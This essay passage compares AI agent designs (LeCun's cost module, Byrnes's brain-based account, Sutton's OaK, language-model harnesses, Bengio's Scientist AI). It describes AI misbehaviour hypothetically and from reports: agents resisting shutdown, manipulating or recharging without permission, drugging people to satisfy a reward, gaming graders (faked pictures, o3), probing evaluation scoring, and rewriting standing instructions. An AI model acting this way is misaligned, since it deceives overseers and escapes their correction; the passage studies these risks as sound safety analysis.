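Suppose that in cell 3 the predictors give "go left" a 0.9 chance of charging and no chance of reaching the parcel. They give "go right" a 0.1 chance of charging and a 0.9 chance of reaching the parcel. With six units of battery, left scores 1.8 and right scores 2.0, so the robot goes right. With five units, left scores 2.7 and right scores 2.1, so it goes left. The predictions are the same, but the fixed circuit gives charging more weight when the battery is lower.

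Rats seem to do something similar. In one experiment, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they avoided the lever. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt, they approached the lever immediately, before tasting the water in that condition. Byrnes proposes that a general estimate of value still marked the lever as bad, but another predictor signalled salt, and innate circuits that registered the shortage overrode the general estimate. A single trained value function could also produce this result if it took the body's salt level as an input and had learned to use it, so the experiment is consistent with Byrnes's theory but doesn't prove it.

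In an emergency, the Steering Subsystem can act without the Learning Subsystem. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which could be a bird of prey, apparently because a detector in the brainstem connects directly to a circuit for running away. A robot could likewise have a circuit that turns it towards the charger when its battery is nearly empty, whatever it was planning to do.

### The evidence and the disputes

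Byrnes's main evidence is that brains process the same sensory signals twice. Signals from the eyes go to the visual cortex, which learns, and to the superior colliculus in the brainstem. According to his theory, the mouse's genome can't connect the visual cortex to the escape circuit because the place where the cortex will store the pattern for a bird isn't fixed in advance. The innate circuit therefore needs its own detector. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for smell, with one pathway to a structure that learns and another to the lateral horn.

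Byrnes also compares how much of the brain the telencephalon takes up in different animals. This region, which largely overlaps with the learning parts, makes up 22 per cent of the brain in frogs, 45 per cent in crocodiles, 51 per cent in chickens, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 87 per cent in humans. This suggests that flexible behaviour needs a large learning system, but it doesn't show that the system starts out empty.

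The neuroscientist David Linden sees the two sensory systems as a clumsy product of evolution, which can't plan ahead. Other researchers compare evolution to the pretraining of a language model, in which a single system starts in a useful state and then adjusts to experience. Byrnes thinks the separate pathways are evidence against this idea. The pathways are decent evidence that some responses are innate, but a brain could have both innate responses and a cortex that evolution had partly prepared for the world.

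The theory also resembles the discredited triune brain theory, which held that evolution added a mammalian layer and then a human layer to a reptilian brain. The earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers. Byrnes accepts this and argues that both of his subsystems have existed, in simpler forms, for at least half a billion years.

It is also unclear which parts of the brain belong in which subsystem. LeCun compares his fixed intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, while Byrnes places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem. If Byrnes is right, the amygdala's responses to particular threats have to be learned. He presents his wider account of motivation as his own view rather than a consensus among neuroscientists.

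### Hawkins's map without motives

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscientist, similarly divides the brain into two parts. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, which Byrnes quotes, he writes that the neocortex learns a model of the world that "by itself has no goals or values". He attributes greed and the drive for self-preservation to older parts of the brain. Hawkins wants to build machines that work like the neocortex, and he argues that they would be no more dangerous than a map lying on a table.

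Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only the map. A machine that gets things done also needs a part that steers it, so its safety depends on a part that Hawkins hardly discusses. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book, which describes "we" as the intelligent model in the neocortex, trapped in a body under the control of an "ignorant brute". If that model had no values, it wouldn't mind being trapped or hope for a better future. Byrnes thinks the wish to understand the universe depends on innate drives just as much as hunger does.

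Both men treat the learned part as having no motivation of its own at the start. This is plausible for a network that has only learned to predict, but less so once rewards have trained the network to act. The corridor policy, for example, keeps fetching the parcel after the source of its rewards is gone. So even if all motivation originally comes from a steering system, a trained machine might still pursue its old goals after an engineer removed that system.

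### Sutton's OaK

Sutton wants to build in much less. According to The Decoder, an agent with his proposed architecture, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), starts with no knowledge of its particular world and learns everything from its own actions, observations and rewards. OaK relies on the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising a single stream of numbers.

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) adds that every component keeps learning as long as the agent runs. Each weight has its own step size, as in Sutton's proposed solution to catastrophic forgetting.

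The agent discovers useful abstractions by repeating five steps, which MIT CSAIL lists in a description of one of Sutton's talks. The corridor robot might go through them like this:

1. Create a feature. The robot learns to recognise when its battery is full.
2. Set a subproblem. The robot tries to make that feature true.
3. Learn to solve it. The solution is called an option, a policy together with a rule for when to stop. Here it is "go left until the battery is full".
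4. Learn a model of the option. From cell 3, the option takes two moves and ends in cell 1 with eight units of battery.
5. Plan with the model. The robot can now treat "recharge" as a single step.

If the robot has also learned an option for reaching the parcel, the plan is "recharge, reach the parcel, recharge", since recharging also brings the parcel home. Two options give only eight possible three-step sequences, compared with 1,024 sequences of ten single moves. This robot goes to the charger because doing so helps it earn the reward for delivering the parcel, not because it was given a hunger term.

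The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Sutton illustrated this process with a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next, finding out what it could do with each. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, gave the example of elite athletes, who often have their own odd names for small parts of their technique, and sometimes no names at all, because they discovered these abstractions by practising.

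In the same interview, Sutton said that nobody had built a system that learns a model and then plans with it, but MuZero did both. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. Even that may be too strong, because LeCun cites a 2022 system, Director, that learned a world model with more than one level and used it to plan. Sutton's more ambitious idea is a system that keeps creating new levels indefinitely, without an engineer choosing them.

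It isn't clear how well OaK would work in a large world. A robot with a camera could invent millions of features, most of them useless, and each would need its own subproblem, option and model. OaK therefore has to rank its features and work on the best ones, which is a version of the problem of relevance.

### What each design builds in

The three designs put the goal in different places:

| | LeCun | Byrnes's account of the brain | OaK |
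|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The modules, the intrinsic cost and the guardrails | Innate drives, simple detectors and learning rules | Learning rules and the source of reward |
| Learned | Perception, world model, critic and fast policies | Concepts, plans and predictors | Features, subproblems, options, models and values |
| Where the goal is | The cost module, with subgoals from the configurator | Drives in the Steering Subsystem, which shape goals in the Learning Subsystem | A reward from outside, plus subproblems the agent sets itself |
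| Why the robot recharges | A low battery has a cost | An innate circuit gives charging more weight | Recharging leads to later reward |

The two designs would respond differently if the owner decided that the parcel should go to cell 2 instead of the charger. In LeCun's design, the owner would change the task term and the planner could adjust at once. An OaK robot would first have to learn from new rewards that going to the old destination was no longer rewarded. It could still use its option for recharging and its model of the corridor, so it would have less to relearn than a robot with only a policy.

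In Byrnes's account, no innate drive is specifically about parcels. Wanting to deliver one would be a learned goal, like wanting to get out of debt, and it could change while the underlying drives stayed the same.

These remain proposals and theories. Researchers have tested parts of LeCun's design, mainly planning with a learned world model, but these tests don't show that all six modules would work together.

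### What should go into the cost module?

LeCun lists many things the intrinsic cost might include but doesn't give a formula for it. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this omission could be disastrous. If the rest of the design works, it will produce a capable agent, and the intrinsic cost will determine what that agent tries to do.

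Byrnes begins with three of LeCun's suggestions: hunger, pain and curiosity. An AI that wants to keep its battery charged has reason to worry that people might not recharge it. It could charm them into doing so or, more reliably, arrange to recharge without their permission. An AI that dislikes pain has reason to stop people from hurting it, and a curious AI has reason to stop them from keeping it somewhere boring.

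Removing these three drives wouldn't solve the problem. Byrnes thinks an AI probably needs curiosity, at least early in training, to learn much. Almost any other aim, such as inventing a better solar cell, also gives an AI reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that an AI can't achieve its aim if it is switched off.

LeCun also suggests intrinsic costs that would make an AI enjoy people's company and dislike their pain. He doesn't explain how to write them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" Engineers would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze its parameters and put it in the cost module.

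Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them a constant supply of heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. The people have company, seem joyful, are full of praise and feel no pain, so the frozen network might give the scene almost perfect ratings. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect that the AI wouldn't pursue this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would. He points out that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, although it would presumably feel good.

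The frozen network may give wrong ratings to scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic may wrongly predict the frozen network's rating of a future scene. A planner makes both problems worse, because search favours plans that these errors make look better than they are. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI that enjoys films of happy people discovers that certain strange textures raise a film's score even further, and it ends up watching those textures on a loop. It then has a reason to stop people from switching the film off.

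The argument depends on how capable the agent is. A hungry corridor robot can only move left or right, so it can't manipulate its owner. The danger arises when an agent has many possible actions and a world model good enough to predict how people will respond, both of which LeCun wants his system to have.

People also have hunger, pain and curiosity, and most of them cooperate with others. Byrnes attributes this cooperation to additional social drives that nobody knows how to program. He points to people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, who understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but don't feel moved by it. Their example suggests that intelligence and good treatment are not enough to produce kindness, but it doesn't show how hard the missing drives would be to build.

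Choosing the right reward is just as much a problem for OaK. Learning all its own abstractions would make an OaK agent better at earning reward, but someone would still have to decide what to reward. Byrnes made the same objection in 2025 to "The Era of Experience", an essay by Sutton and the computer scientist David Silver.

### LeCun's answer

LeCun answers in part that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate, so he argues that a machine won't seek power unless its objectives lead it to. Byrnes can agree and still object, because in his examples the AI seeks control only as a means to something harmless, such as a charged battery.

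In his 2022 paper, LeCun also says that the agent must not be able to change its own intrinsic cost, to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. He adds that specifying an objective is easier than programming every behaviour, and more robust, because the agent can find new ways to satisfy the objective when circumstances change. But if the objective is wrong, the agent can also find ways to satisfy it that nobody wanted, and it can't correct the mistake because the cost is immutable.

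The guardrails are a better reply. Engineers don't have to define human welfare to stop a robot from exceeding a certain force or moving its arm quickly while holding a knife. They can measure these things directly and test each limit separately. LeCun regards AI safety as this kind of engineering problem, and has said that arguments about controlling human-level AI are speculation until someone has a design for it.

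LeCun also expects people to stay in charge. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be cleverer than their supervisor, and says that "we will still be their boss". But the comparison doesn't explain what would make such systems accept supervision.

Byrnes objects most strongly to treating the cost function as a detail to fill in later. If someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, he writes, the question of whether it would care about people should come before the rest of the research. He admits that he doesn't have a solution, although he works on the problem full time. LeCun's guardrails could make robots safer in factories and homes well before anyone finds a solution. But they don't settle what a much more capable agent should want, because its planner could find harmful actions that no guardrail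 covers.

### Is a separate goal easier to inspect?

Giving a goal its own module may let engineers read it directly. They can do this with the robot's hunger term, 8 − b, because b comes from a battery gauge whose meaning stays the same. The goal would be harder to find in a policy's weights.

A guardrail about people is harder to implement because camera pixels don't contain a "person" variable. The cost module has to use the perception module's learned representations. Suppose activation 17 is high when someone is nearby, and the guardrail penalises any plan that makes it high. If the perception module keeps learning, activation 17 may come to represent chairs, while activation 40 represents people. The guardrail's formula hasn't changed, but the robot now avoids chairs and may run into people.

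Byrnes raised this problem in the discussion below his post, after a commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive learned variables rather than raw video. He was unsure how an immutable cost could work if the meaning of its inputs kept changing. He also expected such variables to be hard for people to label. For example, if someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on whether the AI is representing the physical wellbeing or the distress.

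Engineers could freeze the perception module, but then the robot couldn't learn to recognise anything new. Another commenter suggested letting the world model's high-level concepts change, but slowly enough for people and monitoring tools to keep up, perhaps only between versions of the system. This would make the goal more stable but slow down learning.

The cost module could also have its own sensors, as the Steering Subsystem does in Byrnes's theory. A pressure sensor can detect a collision whatever the rest of the robot has learned. Such sensors work best for simple events, and a collision sensor responds too late to avoid the person. To act earlier, the system needs a predictor that learns which situations lead to collisions. The predictor can keep up with changes in the robot's concepts, because each new collision or near miss corrects it. But it is a trained network, so engineers would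 have to inspect it as well as the fixed part.

Byrnes says it helps that the world model and the critic are separate data structures, even if each contains a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret. Engineers know where each one is, what it does and which signals train it, so they can test or change one without the other. For example, they could run the critic on thousands of imagined situations and look for any that get suspiciously high ratings.

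Another commenter doubted that the labels would stay accurate. To perform well, the actor and the critic may both need to learn some of what the world model contains, and the actor may not pursue exactly what the critic values. In the CoinRun agent, for example, the critic and the policy had learned different goals, so an engineer who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

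That mismatch is less likely when a planner chooses every action by its predicted cost, and more likely when a fast policy takes over from the planner. To find out what such a machine will do, engineers would have to test the policy's behaviour as well as read the module that holds its official goal.

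## Agents made from a trained network and a simple loop

The most widely used AI agents each consist of a language model and a program that calls it repeatedly. They have no cost module and no counterpart to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. Their rapid improvement is the best practical argument that goal-directed behaviour needs little beyond a trained network, but the program supplies several things the network lacks.

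### Fixing a tax error

Suppose a shop's website should add 20 per cent tax to its prices, but it charges £10.20 for a £10 item. The owner asks an agent to fix this, and the program around the model does the following:

1. It puts together a text that contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the owner's request.
2. It runs the model on this text. The model writes some reasoning and then requests a tool in a fixed format, for example to run the website's tests.
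3. It recognises the format and runs the tool.
4. It adds the model's output and the tool's result to the text.
5. It returns to step 2, unless the model has replied without requesting a tool or the work has reached a limit on time or cost.

The first result might be "expected 12.00, got 10.20". The model then calls a tool to read the file that calculates tax, which contains the line "rate = 0.02". It changes the rate to 0.2, runs the tests again and, when they pass, reports this to the owner. The job takes five calls to the model and four to tools.

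In symbols, let c be the text so far, F(c) what the model writes, and E the result of the tool it requests. Then

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ followed by F(cₜ) and E(F(cₜ))

This is the loop that produces a chain of thought, with E added. The parameters θ stay fixed. The model's output changes the world through E, and the world's response changes the model's next input. If a second file contains the same mistake, the tests fail again and the model can search for it. The program contains nothing about tax, so the same code could run an agent that books train tickets.

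### What lies outside the network

| Outside the network | What it supplies | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Request and standing instructions | The goal, and some limits on how to pursue it | Work out what they mean in this case |
| Context | Working memory | Decide what to write down and what to use |
| Tools | Ways to observe and act | Choose a tool and its inputs |
| Files and databases | Memory that outlasts the context | Decide what to save and look up |
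| Loop | More steps of computation | Decide when the task is finished |
| Permissions and budgets | Limits that hold whatever the model writes | Nothing |

No row contains a value function, a planner or a rule for what is relevant. In a simple agent, the network has to determine during its calls whether a repair is going well, what to try next and which of the shop's files matter.

*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises current practice as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness is the program around the model. This program can be much longer than the five steps above, and each rule a programmer adds to it moves some of the work from θ into code.

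In 2023, researchers had a longer list of parts. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed a scheme called CoALA. They started from the fact that a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. They borrowed much of their solution from Soar, an older AI program that acts by matching stored if-then rules to its situation. CoALA has four kinds of memory:

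- working memory for current observations, goals and results, such as the failed test
- episodic memory for past experiences, such as last month's repair
- semantic memory for facts, such as that the shop charges no tax on children's clothes
- procedural memory for skills, which lie partly in the model's weights and partly in the program's code.

A CoALA agent can act on the outside world, for example by editing a file. It can also act internally, by retrieving a memory, reasoning or storing new information. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

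Agents of the time used different parts of this scheme. SayCan, a kitchen robot, chose among 551 ready-made skills. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be, and a separately trained value function estimated whether the robot could carry it out. Tree of Thoughts used a hand-written search to explore several lines of reasoning. ReAct, which Sumers and colleagues considered the simplest agent to combine internal and external actions, reasoned and then acted, without a separate step to compare options.

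*Agentic Large Language Models* describes essentially the same loop of reasoning, acting and observing as ReAct. With this loop, the model has to compare any options in its own reasoning. Sumers and colleagues had imagined a future "GPT-N" that would list its options, simulate and evaluate each one, and keep its long-term memory in a very long context. A still later model might do all this in its activations, without writing anything. They thought such extremes unlikely in the near future, but already advised designers to use code sparingly, for general algorithms that make up for a model's weaknesses.

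Long-term memory is one of the less settled parts. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory but objects that CoALA has no separate rules for updating facts and for updating experiences. The shop's tax rate should stay in memory until a new rate replaces it, whereas yesterday's complaint should fade unless it is part of a pattern. A programmer can write rules for this or have the network select what to keep each time.

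### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues against giving each ability its own machinery. It proposes that perception, memory, planning, language and social intelligence can all arise from maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that tries to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, choose where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals. Even a reward for collecting round pebbles could be enough, because a very good collector would have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

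The main example is Go. Researchers used to study openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and had great trouble combining the results. AlphaZero's only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all of these skills together.

Silver and colleagues describe an agent as a function from its history to its next action. The earlier argument about what networks can represent described the best policy in the same way. They don't specify how the function works inside, and it may learn a value function or a world model if that helps it earn reward. Under their hypothesis, planning therefore doesn't need a goal of its own, but an agent can still have a separate planner. LeCun's six modules could even be a good way to maximise reward.

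TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is almost meaninglessly vague and that Silver and colleagues repeat it rather than offer specific evidence. Part of the hypothesis is close to true by definition, because if an environment requires memory, whatever earns the most reward there must have something that works as memory. The substantial claim is that trial and error will find such a system, and they don't guarantee how much experience that would take. They also accept that some knowledge has to come before learning, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion.

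Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, challenge the use of a single number as the reward. A single number could cause problems for the corridor robot, whose total reward combines +1 for the parcel with −10 for running out of power. If the owner later decides that a stranded robot is only a minor nuisance, a policy trained on the total has no separate battery term to turn down.

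Language-model agents support a weaker thesis than the one in "Reward is enough". Silver and colleagues argue there that prediction alone is not enough, because it provides no principle for choosing actions. They accept that a system could learn to act by imitating people, but think it might be limited to what people already do. Learning from records of past behaviour has a similar limit, since records of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Today's agents learn from human text first and from rewards afterwards. The text gives them prior knowledge, as evolution did for the gazelle, so their success is evidence for what reward can do when combined with a vast amount of human knowledge.

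### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives a historical reason to expect the simple loop to outperform more elaborate designs. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress later stalled. The breakthroughs came from general methods that improve as computers get faster. Sutton concluded that designers should build in only methods for discovering things, rather than what people have already discovered.

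For agents, this is a reason against hand-writing rules for when to be curious, what to remember or how to divide a task into subgoals. Anthropic similarly warns that the assumptions a harness encodes about a model's limits soon become outdated.

But Sutton named learning and search as two general methods that make good use of computing power. A planner that searches with a learned world model uses both. His essay is therefore a poor argument against LeCun's planner, though a better one against writing a long list of fixed intrinsic costs by hand.

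In his interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but also depend on human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If he is right, the trained network in today's agents could become another example of the bitter lesson.

### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture, product design, audio editing and data analysis. Each project consists of a client's brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5.

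The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. For each project, three human evaluators compare the two and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The majority decides.

The best of the first six agents, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent, or six projects. Many failures were crude, such as an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one, or a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Almost 18 per cent of the agents' submissions had corrupted files or similar faults.

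| Agent or model | Date | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, and the November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic also lists 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

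An agent working on these projects has to follow a client's wishes through work that would take a person many hours, and notice and correct what is missing. Fable 5.2 did this well enough on about 99 of the 240 projects. These results are strong evidence that a system can pursue a long task without a dedicated motivation module.

The index doesn't measure how agents complete the projects. Evaluators see only the finished work, so an agent that compares several plans and one that follows well-learned routines would get the same mark for the same work. Mazeika and colleagues don't require any particular architecture. They ran GPT-5 in two harnesses, and it completed four projects in one and two in the other. With so few successes, that difference could be chance, but each score still measures the network and the harness together.

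The harness in the July test wasn't very simple. One agent did the work, and a second, playing a demanding client, opened the files, took screenshots and checked them against the brief. The first agent had to try again until the second found no faults or the budget ran out. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety, which helped to create the index, thought this loop turned extra spending into better work. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. A designer had therefore built in a separate evaluation step, although its result depended on a language model's judgement.

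The projects also leave out much of what people do at work, including physical labour, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client along the way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

### Work that a program can't check

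Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the result. The shop's tests either pass or fail, and a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, but there is no such test for a good logo or a tactful letter. This difference may help explain why agents are so good at software and mathematics. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

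A language model can act as the judge, but it may judge badly. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried automated grading on the Remote Labor Index, the grader put GPT-5.5's success rate almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a three-dimensional model, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. Training on that grader's scores could have taught the agent to fake more pictures.

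This is a serious difficulty for training, but it doesn't show that the finished agent needs another module. LeCun's and Sutton's designs also need a way to judge whether a logo is good. People had to grade the projects in the index, so the rise to 41.3 per cent suggests that agents can improve at work that no simple program can check. They may carry over skills from tasks with clear answers, or their developers may have found better ways to grade tasks without them.

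### Physical tasks

The simple loop looks weakest in the physical world, where LeCun's complaint about clearing a dinner table still partly holds. Models are improving quickly even here. On RoboDojo Sim, a test with simulated robots, Anthropic reports scores of 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 64.9 per cent for Fable 5.2, though a simulation leaves out some difficulties, such as worn joints and wet plates.

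Timing is a more basic problem. An agent that reasons for several seconds before each movement would spill a full glass of water, because carrying one requires continual adjustments of grip. One solution is to let the language model choose a skill, such as "pick up the glass", while a faster controller handles the movement, much as SayCan chose among its 551 skills. The fast controller is extra architecture, although it can also be a trained network. Physical tasks are therefore a better reason to use several networks running at different speeds than to add a separate source of motivation.

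### Goals that come from users

An agent of this kind can choose its own tasks after a single instruction, so the objection that it does nothing until someone gives it a task matters less to its behaviour than it seems to. If the owner tells it once to check the website every morning and fix whatever is wrong, a timer can start the loop each day and the agent will decide what to fix. Voyager, an agent that played the game Minecraft in 2023, proposed a new objective for itself whenever it had none.

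Even with a definite task, an agent has to form subgoals that nobody mentioned, such as finding the file that calculates tax. It can also acquire aims that don't serve the task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an evaluation tried to find out how it scored them, though no one had assigned them that aim.

The objection is stronger when it concerns how long a goal lasts, because an agent's goal may exist only as text. Suppose the owner says not to change the prices of existing orders, and the agent later summarises its work without including this. On the next call, the network's input no longer contains the restriction. A harness can solve this particular problem by repeating the original request in every call. This takes a line of code rather than a new kind of module, but the developer has to anticipate the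 problem.

### A scientist with no stake in the answer

If a loop and an instruction can turn a predictor into an agent, it is worth asking whether anyone could build a very capable predictor that stays free of goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who founded LawZero, proposed a way to do this with colleagues in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their Scientist AI would explain the world instead of acting in it or trying to please people. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. To answer a question, it would average over the theories:

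P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose the corridor robot keeps stopping halfway, and the Scientist AI assigns a probability of 0.7 to a worn battery and 0.3 to a jammed wheel. The probability that the robot will still stop with a new battery is 0.1 if the battery is to blame and 0.9 if the wheel is, so the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. A system that used only the most probable theory would estimate 0.1 and be overconfident.

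The design also treats human writing as something to explain. Given an advertisement that calls a drug safe, an ordinary language model learns to continue with similar claims. A Scientist AI should instead consider whether the advertiser made the claim because the drug is safe or because the company wants to sell it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system for research and as a guardrail for other AI. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

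Silver and colleagues regard it as a shortcoming that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions. For Bengio, that is the main attraction. But a few lines of code could supply the missing principle:

a = the action with the highest P(parcel reaches the charger | situation, action)

The predictor still has no preference about parcels, but the robot that follows this rule pursues a goal, which is specified in the question put to the predictor. A Scientist AI would therefore remain harmless only if its owners also controlled which programs could query it and act on the answers.

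A predictor might also influence the world through its answers. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Training that rewarded accurate public forecasts could encourage self-fulfilling ones, but training on records of past events doesn't, because no answer can change what has already happened. This protection weakens if developers later train the system on events that its own forecasts affected.

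Training may also not produce the intended predictor. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the wall because, in training, that worked as well as seeking the coin. A network could likewise answer every training question well while computing something other than the average over theories. Bengio's proposal removes an important reason for a network to acquire goals, which is reward for changing the world, but researchers would still have to test whether the trained network had goals.

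### Why tools become agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", which gave two reasons to expect people to turn such tools into agents.

One is economic, because a tool's advice has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. If an agent takes 200 actions to complete a job and its owner needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals add 100 minutes, which a competitor can save by letting the agent act alone.

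Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because thinking and learning involve choices too. A system can choose where to look in an image, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run. A system that learns to make these choices well should outperform one that only processes what it receives. For example, an agent can check its correction to the shop's code by running the tests, which a tool that only reads the code can't do.

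The economic prediction has held up well. Chatbots that once only gave advice on code now change it themselves, and Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. Systems also clearly benefit from running tests and experiments. But a system can choose where to look in an image with no aim beyond understanding it. The argument from intelligence therefore shows that capable systems will make many choices, and leaves open whether they need lasting goals in the outside world.

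Commercial pressure does not decide every case, either. A hospital may still require a doctor to approve each prescription because one bad mistake would do more harm than the delays. But the pressure makes it hard to keep all AI systems as tools without rules that bind everyone, which is a problem for Bengio's proposal even if a Scientist AI works as intended.

### Adding steering to a language model

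Seth Herd, who spent many years modelling brain systems with Randall O'Reilly, has described more precisely what people might add to a language model. Herd distinguishes three ways to steer a system:

| Type of steering | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | A critic guides training but plays no part in choosing later actions | Opening the fridge whenever you walk past it |
| Look-ahead | The system predicts outcomes and picks an action by their estimated value | AlphaZero considering a move |
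| Chosen goal | The system represents a specific goal and works out the steps to it | Deciding to start a business |

Herd counts learned habit as steering only in a weak sense, and the boundary between the types is vague because enough training could teach a network to behave like a system with one of the others. People have all three types. Choosing an explicit goal is especially powerful because it lets a system reason backwards from the result and split a hard task into easier ones.

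A language model can imitate the last type with very little help. The harness prompts it for a plan to achieve a goal, then gives it the steps one at a time. Herd expected such additions to be irresistible to developers, and dangerous, because they could quickly increase a model's abilities. When Herd wrote this, language-model agents had achieved little outside toy problems and games, so their later progress supports the prediction.

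Herd also saw an advantage in this, because aligning the part that steers a system should be easier than aligning everything it steers. If an agent takes its main goal from a written instruction, its developers can read that instruction and include a requirement to accept correction from people. They couldn't do this with a goal spread across billions of parameters.

This advantage depends on the network treating the instruction as its goal. The written goal and the network's learned tendencies both affect what the agent does, but only the written goal is easy to read. For example, o3 gave an even number to please a grader when the user had asked for an odd one, so someone who had read only the user's request would have expected an odd number.

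Herd accepts that a steering system may match human values only roughly, and that its goals may shift as the network continues to learn. An agent with frozen weights avoids that kind of drift. But its notes can still change from day to day, and if it can edit its standing instructions, it can rewrite the goal its developers were relying on.
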